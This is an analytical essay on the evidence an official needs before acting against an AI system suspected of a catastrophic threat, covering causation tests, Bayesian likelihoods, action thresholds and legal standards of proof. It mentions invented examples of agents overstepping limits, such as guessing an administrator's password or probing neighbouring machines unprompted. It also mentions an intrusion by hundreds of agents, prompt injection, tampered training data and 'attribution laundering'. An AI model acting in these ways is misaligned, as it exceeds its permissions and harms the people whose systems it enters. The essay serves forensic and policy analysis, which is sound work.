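# Evidence standards for attributing a catastrophic threat to a specific AI system before acting

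## What it means to blame a specific AI system

Attribution is the judgement that a particular source caused, or materially contributed to, an event or threat. Epidemiologists attribute an outbreak to a contaminated well, and security firms attribute an intrusion to a criminal gang or a government. An AI system can now be a suspect too, because some of these systems run commands on computers, send messages and move money with little supervision. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a design for recording what such systems do, notes that there are already reports of intrusions that AI largely orchestrated.

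Officials and companies may have to decide quickly whether a particular AI system is behind a catastrophic threat. For example, an intrusion may be spreading through a hospital's network, or the police may have found a credible plot to release a pathogen. The people who could switch the system off, or cut off one of its users, may have only hours, while a full inquiry takes months. They therefore have to decide whether to act on partial evidence. To judge whether that evidence is strong enough, they first need to know what claim it has to support. "The AI did it" is too vague because it could refer to several different culprits and doesn't distinguish between what happened, why it happened and whose fault it was.

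### The layers of an AI system

A model is a trained AI system. Its developer, the company or laboratory that trains it, may keep changing it after release, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. An agent is one running copy of a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line. Many agents can run from a single checkpoint at once, each with its own instructions and its own record of what it has done. The operator is whoever runs the model or gives it its task. Sometimes the developer is also the operator, as when it tests its own agents. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, grew out of such a test. In other cases, the operator is a firm that rents a model from a developer and builds a product around it.

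An accusation against "the AI" may therefore mean any of these:

| What "the AI" names | What the accusation claims | What would remove the source |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | One running copy carried out the harmful act | Stopping that copy |
| Checkpoint | One saved version has a fault that other versions lack | Withdrawing that version |
| Model | A fault or ability common to all versions produced the harm | Withdrawing every version |
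| Developer | Choices in training, testing or release led to the harm | Changing how the developer trains and releases models |
| Operator | The task, data or permissions that the operator supplied led to the harm | Changing the operator's set-up, or ending its access |

A remedy aimed at the wrong target can fail completely. Stopping one agent achieves little if the fault lies in the checkpoint, because the next copy may well do the same thing. Withdrawing a model that millions of people use is a disproportionate response if the problem is that one operator gave it stolen passwords.

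It can be hard to tell what caused an AI system to do harm and who is responsible. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes an imagined case in which a financial advisory firm uses an AI assistant from an outside supplier. Over several weeks the assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and it eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. Somebody may have tampered with the examples used in the model's last round of training, corrupted an entry in the document store that the assistant consults, or hidden instructions in a web page or message, which is known as prompt injection. The developer may have updated the model, or the check that should have stopped the transaction may have been weak. The developer would be responsible for the update and the operator probably for the weak check, but the hidden instructions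 would come from an outsider.

Three honest investigators could easily identify three different culprits because each has access to different evidence. In the imagined case, the firm can read its own logs and documents but cannot look inside the model. The developer can inspect the model, and so can test for tampered training data. A regulator who sees only the model's inputs and outputs has to infer the rest, with less confidence.

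### Four kinds of involvement

Suppose that investigators have found the right agent. They still have to establish how its actions relate to what some person wanted. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, took up this problem in a forensic study of OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that runs on its user's own machine and can control a browser, send email and execute commands. They installed it on a virtual computer, carried out a series of actions, and saved an image of the disk after each one, so that a comparison of successive images would show which files had changed. For the last stage of an investigation they propose to sort the agent's actions into four classes. (The classes are theirs; the examples here are invented.)

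- *Directly instructed.* A person used the model as a tool. The user orders the agent to copy a rival's customer database, and it does.
- *Interpretively derived from an ambiguous instruction.* The user asks the agent to get a backup server working again, and the agent guesses an administrator's password in order to do so.
- *Autonomously initiated.* The agent acts without any request that covers what it does. Having finished its task, it starts to probe neighbouring machines.
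- *Indeterminate.* The evidence does not settle which of the other three is right.

The categories are less distinct than their labels suggest. Gruber and Hilgert rightly describe a spectrum, because every instruction leaves something open to interpretation. They do not measure how often two examiners would classify the same action the same way.

The main evidence is the session transcript, a file in which OpenClaw stores the user's messages, the model's replies and its tool calls. An examiner starts from the harmful action and works backwards to whatever prompted it. OpenClaw agents can create subordinate agents and give them tasks, and the subordinate's transcript records those orders under the label "user", so an examiner who read only that file might conclude that a human had given them. A scheduled action can look spontaneous because no request comes immediately before it, although the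 user may have asked for it weeks earlier. Rerunning the episode may not reproduce the action. In the OpenClaw experiments, the same request for a reminder could lead the agent to create a scheduled job on one run and edit a notes file on another.

The model's written reasoning may not provide a reliable explanation. Some providers release only a summary of it, and Gruber and Hilgert cite work in which models' reasoning frequently omitted the cues that had shaped their answers.

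"Indeterminate" is therefore likely to be a common finding, and it is an acceptable one. Investigators may be certain that an agent ran a destructive command without knowing why. The reason hardly matters for stopping the command, but it matters a good deal for predicting what happens next. If a person gave the order, the danger follows that person, who can switch to another model tomorrow. If the model's own tendencies produced the act, every other agent running from the same checkpoint comes under suspicion. In a biological plot, the usual worry is the first case, in which a person with a harmful aim asks a model for help. Investigators then want to know the uplift, which is the increase in that person's chance of success.

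### Cause, intent and liability

Discussion of instructions and initiative easily turns into discussion of guilt. Sardianos and colleagues complain that current practice conflates what happened, what caused it and who is responsible, although each needs its own evidence. They would ask for stronger evidence before naming a responsible party than before asserting a cause.

Something can cause an outcome without intending it. In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern define both notions formally and deliberately leave out intentions. In one of their examples, a doctor treats a patient who has high blood pressure with a drug that is dangerous to people with that condition, and the patient dies. The treatment caused the death, but if the doctor had no idea of the side effect, the doctor's degree of blame is zero, because Chockler and Halpern calculate blame from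 what a person believed before acting. A lawyer might reply that the danger is well documented, so the doctor ought to have checked and known about it. If blame is calculated from what the doctor ought to have known, it is high.

The case of a developer and a checkpoint has the same structure as that of the doctor and the drug. The checkpoint may be a cause of the harm regardless of what the developer knew about it. Whether the developer is culpable depends on what its tests had shown, or on which tests it should have run.

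"Responsibility and Blame: A Structural-Model Approach" describes a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of whom knows which. Only that marksman causes the death, but if each thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each bears one tenth of the blame. A court may take an interest in all ten, but somebody who wants to prevent a second shot needs to find the rifle with live bullets. An official dealing with an attack in progress is in that position. Cutting off an agent does not convict anyone or require a theory of what the agent wanted.

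### The but-for test

The usual starting point for testing causation is the but-for test, under which a source is a cause of an event if the event would not have happened without it.

"Without it" can mean several things. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) discusses a legal case in which a woman took 80 milligrams of Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, every day for three years and developed diabetes. To judge whether the drug caused her diabetes, one could compare her actual history with one in which she took none, took 40 milligrams a day, or took the full dose for only two years, and the answers may differ. The event being explained must also be specified. Some countries paused the AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021 after a few recipients had blood clots. When it emerged that such clots were rarer among recipients than in the general population, attention shifted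 to one unusual kind of clot, which was a different event and had to be assessed separately.

Whether an AI model passes the but-for test can depend on the comparison chosen. "Without the model" might mean without any AI, with last month's checkpoint, or with a competitor's model that the attacker already had open. If the attacker would have received the same help elsewhere, the model fails the test, even if investigators find its output in the malicious code. A but-for finding therefore means little until the investigator names the comparison. For someone considering a shutdown, the sensible comparison is with whatever the attackers would turn to once the model was gone.

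The test also gives the wrong answer when more than one cause would have been enough to produce the event. Chockler and Halpern borrow an example from the philosophical literature. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, so her throw fails the but-for test even though it broke the bottle.

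### Degree of responsibility

They fix this by letting the surrounding circumstances change before applying the test. Suzy's throw counts as a cause because, if Billy does not throw, whether the bottle breaks depends on her. A further condition excludes Billy's throw, which hit nothing. A source's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the fewest other changes that would make the source decisive. Anything that is not a cause scores 0.

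For example, if Mr B wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of his voters is decisive, so *k* is 0 and each scores 1. If he wins 11–0, five others would have to switch sides before any one voter became decisive, so *k* is 5 and each scores 1/6.

Suppose 700 agents, about the number in the Hugging Face intrusion, carry out an attack that needs only 100 (an invented figure). The attack would still succeed if any one agent were removed, so no agent is a but-for cause. An agent would become decisive only if 600 others dropped out, so its degree of responsibility is 1/601, or less than 0.2%. But if all 700 run on the same model and nothing would have replaced it, removing the model would stop the attack. The model is therefore a but-for cause, with a degree of responsibility of 1.

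The score of 1/601 is low because there were many spare agents, which makes going after them one at a time hopeless. Reading it as a sign that nobody need act would be a bad mistake. The score is also not a share of the blame, since 700 scores of 1/601 add up to more than 1, and the scores of the six winning voters in the close election add up to 6. Lawyers deal with surplus causes using Wright's NESS test, which *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares with the structural definition. Under that test, a factor is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Any 100 of the attacking agents form such a set, so every agent counts as a cause.

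An adversary could exploit the weakness of the but-for test. Sardianos and colleagues use the term "attribution laundering" for spreading an act over interchangeable agents so that none is a but-for cause. To detect it, they take the harm that investigators could have averted by removing all the agents together, subtract the sum of what they could have averted by removing each one alone, and divide the difference by the first quantity. They call the result the synergy residual. In the invented attack, removing all the agents averts the harm and removing any single one averts none of it, so the residual is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible value. For three agents in a chain, each indispensable, it would be (1 − 3)/1 = −2. Nobody has yet calibrated the measure, and Sardianos and colleagues concede that a system with spare copies for reliability would raise the same alarm as one that an adversary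 had built to evade blame.

Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that degree of responsibility qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility. But Sardianos and colleagues cite a 2026 study with human subjects in which no formal measure agreed consistently with people's judgements. They also use a later definition of cause, which lets investigators hold other events fixed only at the values they actually took. The formula 1/(*k* + 1) no longer applies under that definition. The degree of responsibility is safest as a description of how much redundancy an attack had, and it should not be treated as a verdict on blame.

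### Probability of causation

Both of these tests assume that somebody knows how the event came about. Sometimes nobody does. A person used a model, the attack succeeded, and the only guide is how such attempts usually turn out. The probability of causation is the chance that a success which occurred with the model would not have occurred without it. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the simplest formula for it, together with the assumptions on which the formula rests:

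probability of causation = (p1 − p0) / p1

Here p1 is the chance of success with the model and p0 the chance without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that attacks on water utilities succeed 6% of the time with a certain model and 4% of the time without it. The formula gives (6 − 4)/6, or one third. Six of every hundred attempts with the model succeed, and four of those six would have succeeded anyway. If one such attack has succeeded, the odds are therefore two to one that the model made no difference.

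That conclusion needs two assumptions. One, which epidemiologists call "no prevention", is that the model never causes an attacker to fail who would have succeeded without it. Models do give bad advice, and if this one does, the four attackers who would have succeeded unaided may not all be among the six who succeeded with it. In the extreme case, the model caused all four to fail and six others to succeed, and the probability of causation is 100%. Tian and Pearl show that without this assumption the formula gives only a lower bound, so the true probability in the example could be anywhere from one third to 100%.

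Courts have faced this problem in cases about drugs and chemicals, where they have often required that exposure more than double the risk. A risk ratio above 2 puts the probability of causation above one half if the other assumption, described below, holds. But Dawid and Musio stress that a ratio below 2, such as the 1.5 in the example, does not show that the probability is below one half.

The other assumption is no confounding, which here means that the people who chose the model would have done about as well without it as the people who did not choose it. If this assumption fails, the same raw figures of 6% and 4% can fit different probabilities of causation, even with no prevention. If skilled attackers prefer the model and would have succeeded 6% of the time without it, the probability falls to zero. If the model attracts beginners who would have succeeded only 2% of the time without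 it, the probability rises to two thirds.

Information about the particular suspect can narrow the range for the probability of causation. Suppose half of the attackers in each group are beginners, who succeed 4% of the time with the model and never without it, while the other half are trained attackers, who succeed 8% of the time either way. The average success rates are again 6% with the model and 4% without it, and the average probability of causation is again one third. But the probability is 100% for a beginner and, if the model never causes an attack to fail that would otherwise have succeeded, zero for a trained attacker.

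All these figures concern an attack that has already happened. Dawid and Musio distinguish such questions about the causes of effects from questions about the effects of causes. An official deciding whether to cut off access to the model mostly faces the second kind, because they need to know how many fewer attacks would succeed. On the original figures, and without confounding, cutting off access would prevent two successful attacks in every hundred attempts, provided the attackers find no substitute. That is next to nothing for a model used in ten attempts, but it is 200 successful attacks for one used in ten thousand. Restricting a model may therefore be well worthwhile even if it was probably irrelevant to the attack under investigation.

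### Prior probability and likelihood ratio

The probability of causation takes for granted that the attacker used the model. Very often that is the very thing in dispute, and investigators have to infer it from traces. Two quantities govern the inference. The prior probability is how probable a hypothesis was before the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if that hypothesis is true than if a rival is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the rule that joins them, which is Bayes' theorem in its odds form:

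posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Suppose an attack on a water utility succeeds, and before reading the logs, investigators put the chance that the attacker used the model at 10%, or prior odds of 1 to 9. They then find a distinctive sequence of commands in the logs. This sequence appears in 80% of attacks that involve the model and 10% of those that do not (these numbers are again invented), so the likelihood ratio is 8. The posterior odds are 8 to 9, or a probability of about 47%, so even with this strong evidence, it is slightly more likely that the attacker did not use the model.

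People tend to confuse the chance of the evidence given innocence with the chance of innocence given the evidence, which can make almost any match look conclusive. In the encyclopedia's example, an expert testifies that a person who had not left the blood at a crime scene would have a 5% chance of matching it. If the prior probability that the defendant left the blood is 1%, a match raises it to about 17%, not the 95% that this confusion suggests.

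Priors are hard to estimate when the suspect is an AI system, because there is no long record of such attacks from which to take a base rate. The same log evidence would raise a prior of 1% to a posterior of about 7%, and a prior of 50% to one of 89%. Two competent teams could therefore agree on every line of the logs and still reach very different conclusions. It is more honest to state a range for the prior and calculate the resulting range for the posterior.

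The odds form can also mislead because it compares only two hypotheses, and there may be others. Suppose investigators initially give the model a 10% probability of being responsible, a known criminal gang 30%, and a catch-all hypothesis, covering explanations nobody has listed yet, 60%. If the model would have left the command sequence 80% of the time and the gang 10% of the time, the evidence moves the odds of model to gang from 1:3 to 8:3. Somebody who forgot the catch-all would conclude that the model is 73% likely to be responsible. If the unlisted explanations would also have produced the sequence 10% of the time, the correct figure is 47%.

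Further evidence multiplies the odds again, but only if it is independent of the earlier evidence, given each hypothesis. In 1964, Los Angeles prosecutors charged a couple with robbery because they fitted an unusual description. An expert multiplied the frequencies of the features, including a beard and a moustache, as if they were independent, and calculated a 1 in 12 million chance that a couple would have them all. The jury convicted, but the Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction in 1968, in part because nobody had shown that the features were independent. Two suspicious log entries that the same program wrote for the same reason are dependent in much the same way.

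On the invented figures, there is a 47% chance that the attacker used the model. If the attacker did use it, and the assumptions behind the simple formula hold, there is a one-in-three chance that the attack would have failed without it. Multiplying these gives a probability of about 16% that the attacker used the model and needed it to succeed, provided the command sequence doesn't affect the second probability.

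## How sure one must be before acting

A 47% chance that an attacker used a particular model may be more than enough to justify one response and far too little to justify another. The evidence standard for an action is how strong the evidence must be before someone takes it. That standard depends on how much harm would result from acting wrongly and from wrongly failing to act. Decision theory offers a simple way to turn those harms into a number.

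### The action threshold

Suppose an official can either act against a suspected system or leave it alone. Let *p* be the probability that the system is responsible. If it is, acting produces a net gain *B*, which is the harm averted less whatever the action itself costs. If it is not, acting produces a net loss *C*, such as the work that innocent users could not do. The expected gain from acting is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*. Acting is the better choice when this is above zero, which means when *pB* is greater than *C* − *pC*. Adding *pC* to both sides and dividing by *C* + *B* gives the rule:

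act when *p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

The right-hand side is the action threshold.

How much evidence is enough depends on the action, as two invented cases show. Harms and benefits are in arbitrary units. A one-day pause of a single model does little damage if the model is not behind the attack, so *C* is 1, and it averts a good deal if the model is, so *B* is 50. The threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. In the second case, officials are considering a strike to destroy a data centre where they think the attack is running. *B* is again 50, but *C* is 200, because nobody can undo the strike if the data centre had nothing to do with the attack. The threshold is 200/250, or 80%. An official who put the probability at 47% in both cases should order the pause and refuse the strike.

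The rule is often easier to use with odds. Acting is worthwhile when the odds that the system is responsible exceed *C* to *B*, which is 1 to 50 for the pause and 4 to 1 for the strike. Dividing those odds by the prior odds gives the likelihood ratio that new evidence must exceed. In the water utility example, the prior odds were 1 to 9, so a pause was justified before anybody read the logs. The strike needed a likelihood ratio above 36, but the command sequence in the logs had a ratio of only 8. If the prior probability had been 1%, the pause would have needed a likelihood ratio above about 2 and the strike one above 396.

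Nobody will know *C* and *B* exactly, but rough figures may be good enough. If the pause did five times as much harm, its threshold would rise only to 9%. Halving the harm from a mistaken strike would lower the strike's threshold to 67%, and doubling it would raise the threshold to 89%. At a probability of 47%, the official would still order the pause and not the strike in each of these cases.

A more serious mistake is to overstate *B*. If the attackers would switch to a rival's model and recover half of what they had lost, *B* falls to 25 and the threshold for the strike rises to 89%. The official must also make sure that *p* and *B* refer to the same claim. In the invented water utility example, there was a 47% chance that the attacker used the model, but only a 16% chance that the attacker both used and needed it. The official can multiply 16% by the full gain, or 47% by a gain already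 reduced to allow for attacks that would have succeeded without the model, but multiplying 16% by the reduced gain would count the same doubt twice.

The rule compares acting now against one suspect with not acting at all. It doesn't settle how to choose among several suspects or when to stop gathering evidence.

### Legal standards of proof

The law professor John Kaplan reached the same rule in 1968, when he applied decision theory to jury verdicts. Under his rule, as Ligertwood explains in *The Uncertainty of Proof* (1976), a jury should convict when the probability of guilt exceeds 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where Di is the disutility of convicting an innocent person and Dg the disutility of acquitting a guilty one. With *C* for Di and *B* for Dg, this becomes *C*/(*C* + *B*). The eighteenth-century jurist Blackstone thought it better to acquit ten guilty men than to convict one innocent man. If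 that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the jury needs a probability above 10/11, or about 91%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it needs a probability above one half.

The formula also works backwards. Given a standard of proof, it yields the ratio of costs that would justify that standard:

| Standard in American courts | Where it applies | Rough probability | Implied ratio of *C* to *B* |
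|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | Most civil suits | Above 50% | 1 to 1 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Some graver civil matters, such as fraud and loss of citizenship | About 75% | 3 to 1 |
| Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal trials | About 95% | 19 to 1 |

Only the first percentage is close to official. Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012) mentions 75% as a figure some people loosely associate with clear and convincing evidence. Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) cites a survey in which almost a third of judges equated proof beyond reasonable doubt with certainty, while more than two thirds put it at 95% or lower.

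A 2% threshold for a pause is far below any standard in the table. It would be outrageously low for a conviction, but a pause is a precaution, and people take most precautions at similarly low thresholds. The 80% threshold for a strike falls between clear and convincing evidence and proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Lawyers often justify the criminal standard of proof by pointing to the high stakes. Kaplow replies that high stakes also make wrongful acquittals worse, and that increasing both harms by the same factor doesn't change the balance between them. Likewise, if a false attribution of a catastrophic threat and a missed one both become a hundred times more harmful, the threshold for acting stays the same. Anyone who wants to raise or lower it because so much is at stake needs to show that one error has become worse relative to the other.

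Ligertwood objects that criminal courts do not use Kaplan's formula. He imagines a man on trial for one burglary during a spate of them. If the man committed them all, acquitting him would do great harm. If he is innocent, convicting him might seem to do little harm, because he has a bad reputation, no job and no family to support. A jury that applied the formula could convict him on slight evidence. The law forbids this by fixing the standard of proof in advance and not letting the jury weigh the consequences of its verdict. In *Trial by Mathematics*, Tribe objects more broadly that mathematical methods at trial would conflict with values too important to sacrifice.

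Civil courts come closer to using a sliding threshold. In *Briginshaw v Briginshaw*, a 1938 Australian divorce case involving alleged adultery, Justice Dixon held that a court's "reasonable satisfaction" depends partly on how grave the allegation is and what follows from a finding. But Ligertwood points out that Australian judges are supposed to ignore some consequences, such as whether a driver has insurance.

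The burglary example exposes a weakness in the formula, which allows any value of *C*, however unfair. An official might rate the cost of a mistaken shutdown as trivial because the system's users are foreign or its developer is unpopular. Setting thresholds for whole classes of action before an incident begins would remove much of that temptation, and a pause and a strike could still have different thresholds.

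### Standards that change behaviour

Kaplow objects more fundamentally to the usual standards, which all depend on how likely it is that the party before the court did the harmful act. He thinks a standard of proof should depend instead on how it will affect what people do next. A lower standard increases the penalty wrongdoers can expect, which deters some of them. It also increases the penalty innocent people can expect, because courts sometimes mistake harmless acts for harmful ones, and this discourages useful activity. The best standard balances the two effects. It may be well below 50% if the harmful acts do extreme damage and are easy to deter, and little useful activity is at risk. It should be very high if the acts do little damage, hardly anybody would be deterred, and much useful activity is at risk.

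Suppose a government plans to fine developers whose models contribute to attacks. On Kaplow's view, the standard of proof should depend on how many developers would test their models more carefully, and how many would withhold useful models for fear of a mistaken fine. The probability that a particular developer was at fault does not directly affect either number. Kaplow also shows that a stricter standard can increase the number of mistaken findings, because weaker deterrence leads to more harmful acts and therefore more investigations, some of which identify the wrong culprit.

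Kaplow treats decisions about future conduct differently. When an agency licenses a restaurant, approves a drug or blocks a merger, its main purpose is to permit or prevent what would happen next. He compares this to medical treatment. Doctors deciding whether to operate weigh the benefit to patients who have the disease against the harm to those who do not, and the chance of each. They would not set the standard for surgery by declaring it better to leave ten sick patients untreated than to operate on one healthy one.

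Under Kaplow's condition for this kind of decision, prohibition is worthwhile if the number of harmful cases, times the probability that a harmful case would produce evidence of the strength observed, times the net gain from preventing one (*B*), exceeds the corresponding product for harmless cases, which uses the net loss from preventing one (*C*). The ratio of the two numbers of cases is the prior odds and the ratio of the two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, so the condition is the same as the action threshold. It applies to pausing a model but not to fining the developer.

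Kaplow notes that revoking a licence both prevents future harm and punishes past conduct. A compulsory pause can do some of each, and developers would presumably see it as a punishment if they lost customers because of it. They might respond by improving their safeguards. But if a few suspicious log entries were enough to trigger a pause, some might keep fewer logs.

### Likelihood and confidence

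An official can compare a probability with a threshold only if the investigators provide the probability. *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in 2015, requires US intelligence analysts to express likelihoods using one of two fixed sets of terms. In one set, "almost no chance" means 1–5%, "very unlikely" 5–20%, "unlikely" 20–45%, "roughly even chance" 45–55%, "likely" 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%.

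These terms can mislead an official who has to apply the thresholds. An official told that a model is "unlikely" to be behind an attack may well do nothing, even though the term covers probabilities from 20% to 45%, at least ten times the 2% threshold for the hypothetical pause. The official might also treat "likely" as sufficient grounds for the strike, when it falls short of what the strike requires. "Almost no chance" includes probabilities on both sides of the 2% threshold, so the official would have to ask for a number.

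Confidence is separate from likelihood. It reflects how much source material supports a judgement, how good that material is, and how coherent the reasoning is. To prevent confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. A statement such as "we have high confidence that the model is unlikely to be responsible" leaves many readers unsure whether the model has been cleared. Even so, according to National Intelligence University, agencies have used confidence levels inconsistently because the directive did not define them.

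Suppose two teams both report a 47% chance that a model is responsible. One has spent a month comparing complete logs from several victims, while the other has a single log that the attacker could have altered. If the official must decide immediately and has no other options, the decision should be the same in both cases, since only the probability enters the formula. But another day's work could easily move the second team's estimate to 5% or 90%. Low confidence is therefore a reason to prefer an action that the official can reverse. It is not a reason to lower the 47%, because the team should already have accounted for possible tampering in its estimate.

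### Inductive risk

Investigators don't always give a probability. When they write "we attribute this attack to model X" in a report, they are saying that the evidence passed some threshold, but not what the threshold was.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that accepting any hypothesis requires a value judgment. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that it is probable enough, and how probable it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had required themselves to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had even asked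 themselves the question. Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*, credits the philosopher Carl Hempel with the phrase "inductive risk", the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Heather Douglas has since revived the argument, holding that the practical consequences of error should influence how much evidence scientists demand.

Jeffrey (1956) argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do about it. His example was a batch of polio vaccine. A doctor wants to know whether it is safe for children, and a vet wants to know whether it is safe for pet monkeys. The evidence could be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children. A scientist who declares the vaccine safe or unsafe would then fail one of them, but both could use a probability.

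Rudner had anticipated this. He argued that a scientist who states that the probability is 90% accepts the hypothesis that it is 90%, so stating probabilities does not avoid accepting hypotheses. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he admitted that Rudner's point was weighty and that nobody had a fully satisfactory theory of how evidence confers probability.

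Jeffrey's division of labour seems to me clearly the better practice for attributing attacks. A developer considering a pause, a regulator considering a fine and a government considering a strike may all have to rely on the same forensic finding. If the investigators adopt a 50% threshold and report that they "cannot attribute" the attack, the developer may wrongly conclude that there is no case for a pause.

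Rudner is still right that values enter earlier. Someone has to decide whether an ambiguous log entry counts as part of the command sequence, and an examiner who fears missing a culprit will probably include it. But investigators can disclose such choices and repeat the calculation with the opposite ones. If leaving out the doubtful entries reduced the likelihood ratio in the water utility example from 8 to 3, the probability would drop from 47% to 25%. The pause would still be justified, so the dispute over the entries would not need to be settled first.

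### Bare statistics

The discussion so far has ignored where a probability comes from, but many people object to relying on one that comes from statistics alone. In Thomson's best-known example, a taxi weaves across the road at night and causes Mrs Smith to crash, but she can't see its colour. Six in ten of the taxis on the road that night belong to Red Cab, one of the town's two taxi companies. The probability that Red Cab caused the accident is therefore 60%, which should satisfy the preponderance standard, yet most people are uncomfortable with making the company pay.

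Assigning blame on statistical evidence alone still seems wrong at higher probabilities. In another of Thomson's cases, two men independently shoot at a third, one with 95 pellets and the other with five, and a single pellet kills him. That pellet is 95% likely to have come from the first man's gun, but convicting him of murder on that basis seems wrong. *Statistical evidence and individual litigants* gives a version of the gatecrasher case in which a football ground sells 100 tickets and counts 1,000 spectators. Any one of them is 90% likely to have got in without paying, but it seems wrong to hold a spectator liable on that evidence alone. Ross notes that psychologists have found the same reluctance in experiments and call it the "Wells effect".

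Thomson suspects that people want evidence with the right causal connection to the alleged fact. If a witness says the taxi looked red, the taxi's color would explain the testimony if it was in fact red. If Red Cab had held a drunken party for its drivers that evening, the party would explain the accident. The proportion of red taxis in the town has neither connection. Thomson grants that causally connected, or "individualized", evidence need not be more reliable, since eyewitnesses can be wrong more often than a good statistic. It is hard to say exactly what such evidence adds, and *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* (2015) offers counterexamples to the causal account and to a rival one.

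Courts are not consistent about accepting statistical evidence. Sridharan (2025) observes in *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* that they accept it in cases about poisonous substances. In these cases, a plaintiff must show that the substance can cause the illness and that it did so in this instance. Plaintiffs often use population studies to show the first. To show the second, they often rely on an expert who rules out other causes, a method Sridharan also regards as statistical.

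Suppose that 80% of solved intrusions by AI agents involved model X (an invented figure), and that a new intrusion has left no useful traces. I don't think investigators should blame X on the statistic alone. By the same reasoning, they would blame X for every unsolved intrusion, including those that other models carried out. X's developer would be blamed even if it had behaved well on this occasion, and the developers of the other models would always escape blame. This would do very little to encourage care, which is the purpose Kaplow assigns to liability. To blame X, investigators need some trace that X's involvement would explain, such as a sequence of commands that X tends to produce.

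Pausing X, by contrast, does not require accusing it of a past act, and a base rate is a good prior probability. But the 80% figure is much weaker evidence about *B* than it appears. If X also accounts for 80% of all use of AI agents, it may be no more dangerous than its rivals. Pausing it would then inconvenience many people, and attackers might switch to a rival. If X accounts for only 10% of use, something about it probably attracts or helps attackers, and a pause is more likely to avert harm.

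A strike is the awkward case for the formula, because if the statistic were 85% instead of 80%, the formula would permit destroying a data centre merely because it was running X. I think severe and irreversible actions should require individualized evidence as well as a probability above the threshold. A government that struck on the statistic alone would strike the same developer's data centres after every untraced attack and have no way to notice when it was wrong. Civil law offers some support for this requirement, at least on the reading in *Liability for Possible Wrongs*, under which even the ordinary burden of proof requires a belief based on evidence specific to the occasion.

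### Huge stakes and repeated false alarms

When the threat is a catastrophe, *B* may be so large that the threshold falls almost to zero. Jeffrey shows how this happens in arguments like Pascal's wager, where an immense reward makes it worth acting on a slim chance. If success gains 1,000 and wasted effort loses 1, acting is rational at a probability of 0.001. If *B* is a million and *C* is 1, the threshold is about one in a million. With a threshold that low, anyone who described a horrible enough plot could get a model switched off, and an attacker could shut down a system that hospitals depend on by planting a little false evidence.

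*B* is the harm that the action would avert, not the size of the catastrophe, and misreading it causes part of the trouble. If pausing a guilty model would reduce the chance of a million-unit disaster by only one in a thousand, *B* is about 1,000. The threshold is then about 0.1%, which is low but a thousand times higher than before. *C* may also include huge stakes, for example if a mistaken strike could start a war.

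The remaining problem comes from judging each alarm on its own. The MIT OpenCourseWare teaching notes *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* raise a similar worry about trials, where one has to consider the effect of courts applying a procedure repeatedly. Suppose 100 alarms arrive in a year, each with a 3% chance of being right, and officials pause a model every time. If each mistaken pause does 1 unit of harm (*C*) and each correct one brings 50 units of benefit (*B*), they can expect to gain 150 from three correct pauses and lose 97 on the rest, a net gain of 53. But false alarms also do lasting damage, because operators learn to evade the orders and users move to systems that nobody monitors. If that damage adds 2 to the harm from each false alarm, *C* becomes 3, the threshold rises to 5.7%, and the same 100 pauses produce a net loss of 141.

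These numbers are invented, but they suggest how to deal with tiny probabilities. Officials should estimate *C* for a policy of responding to every alarm of a certain kind, including those adversaries would fake once they knew about the policy. Officials who do this will rarely end up with a very small threshold. Such a threshold would also be hard to apply, because nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance that a model is responsible from a one-in-a-thousand chance.

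Some people prefer to ignore probabilities and choose the action whose worst result is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed such a rule, called minimax, for cases where there is no basis for a prior probability. Jeffrey considers it too pessimistic for general use, though he allows that extreme caution is sometimes right. Here the rule would not be reliably cautious. The worst result of pausing is a loss of 1 and the worst result of not pausing is forgoing a gain of 50, so officials following the rule would pause on any rumour. For the strike, the corresponding figures are 200 and 50, so they would not strike even if they were 99% sure.

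### Explanations that nobody has listed

Every calculation of *p* depends on a list of suspects, and the true culprit may not be on it. When the intrusion at Hugging Face began, a sensible list would have included criminals and hostile governments, but it might well have left out a test that an AI developer was running on its own agents.

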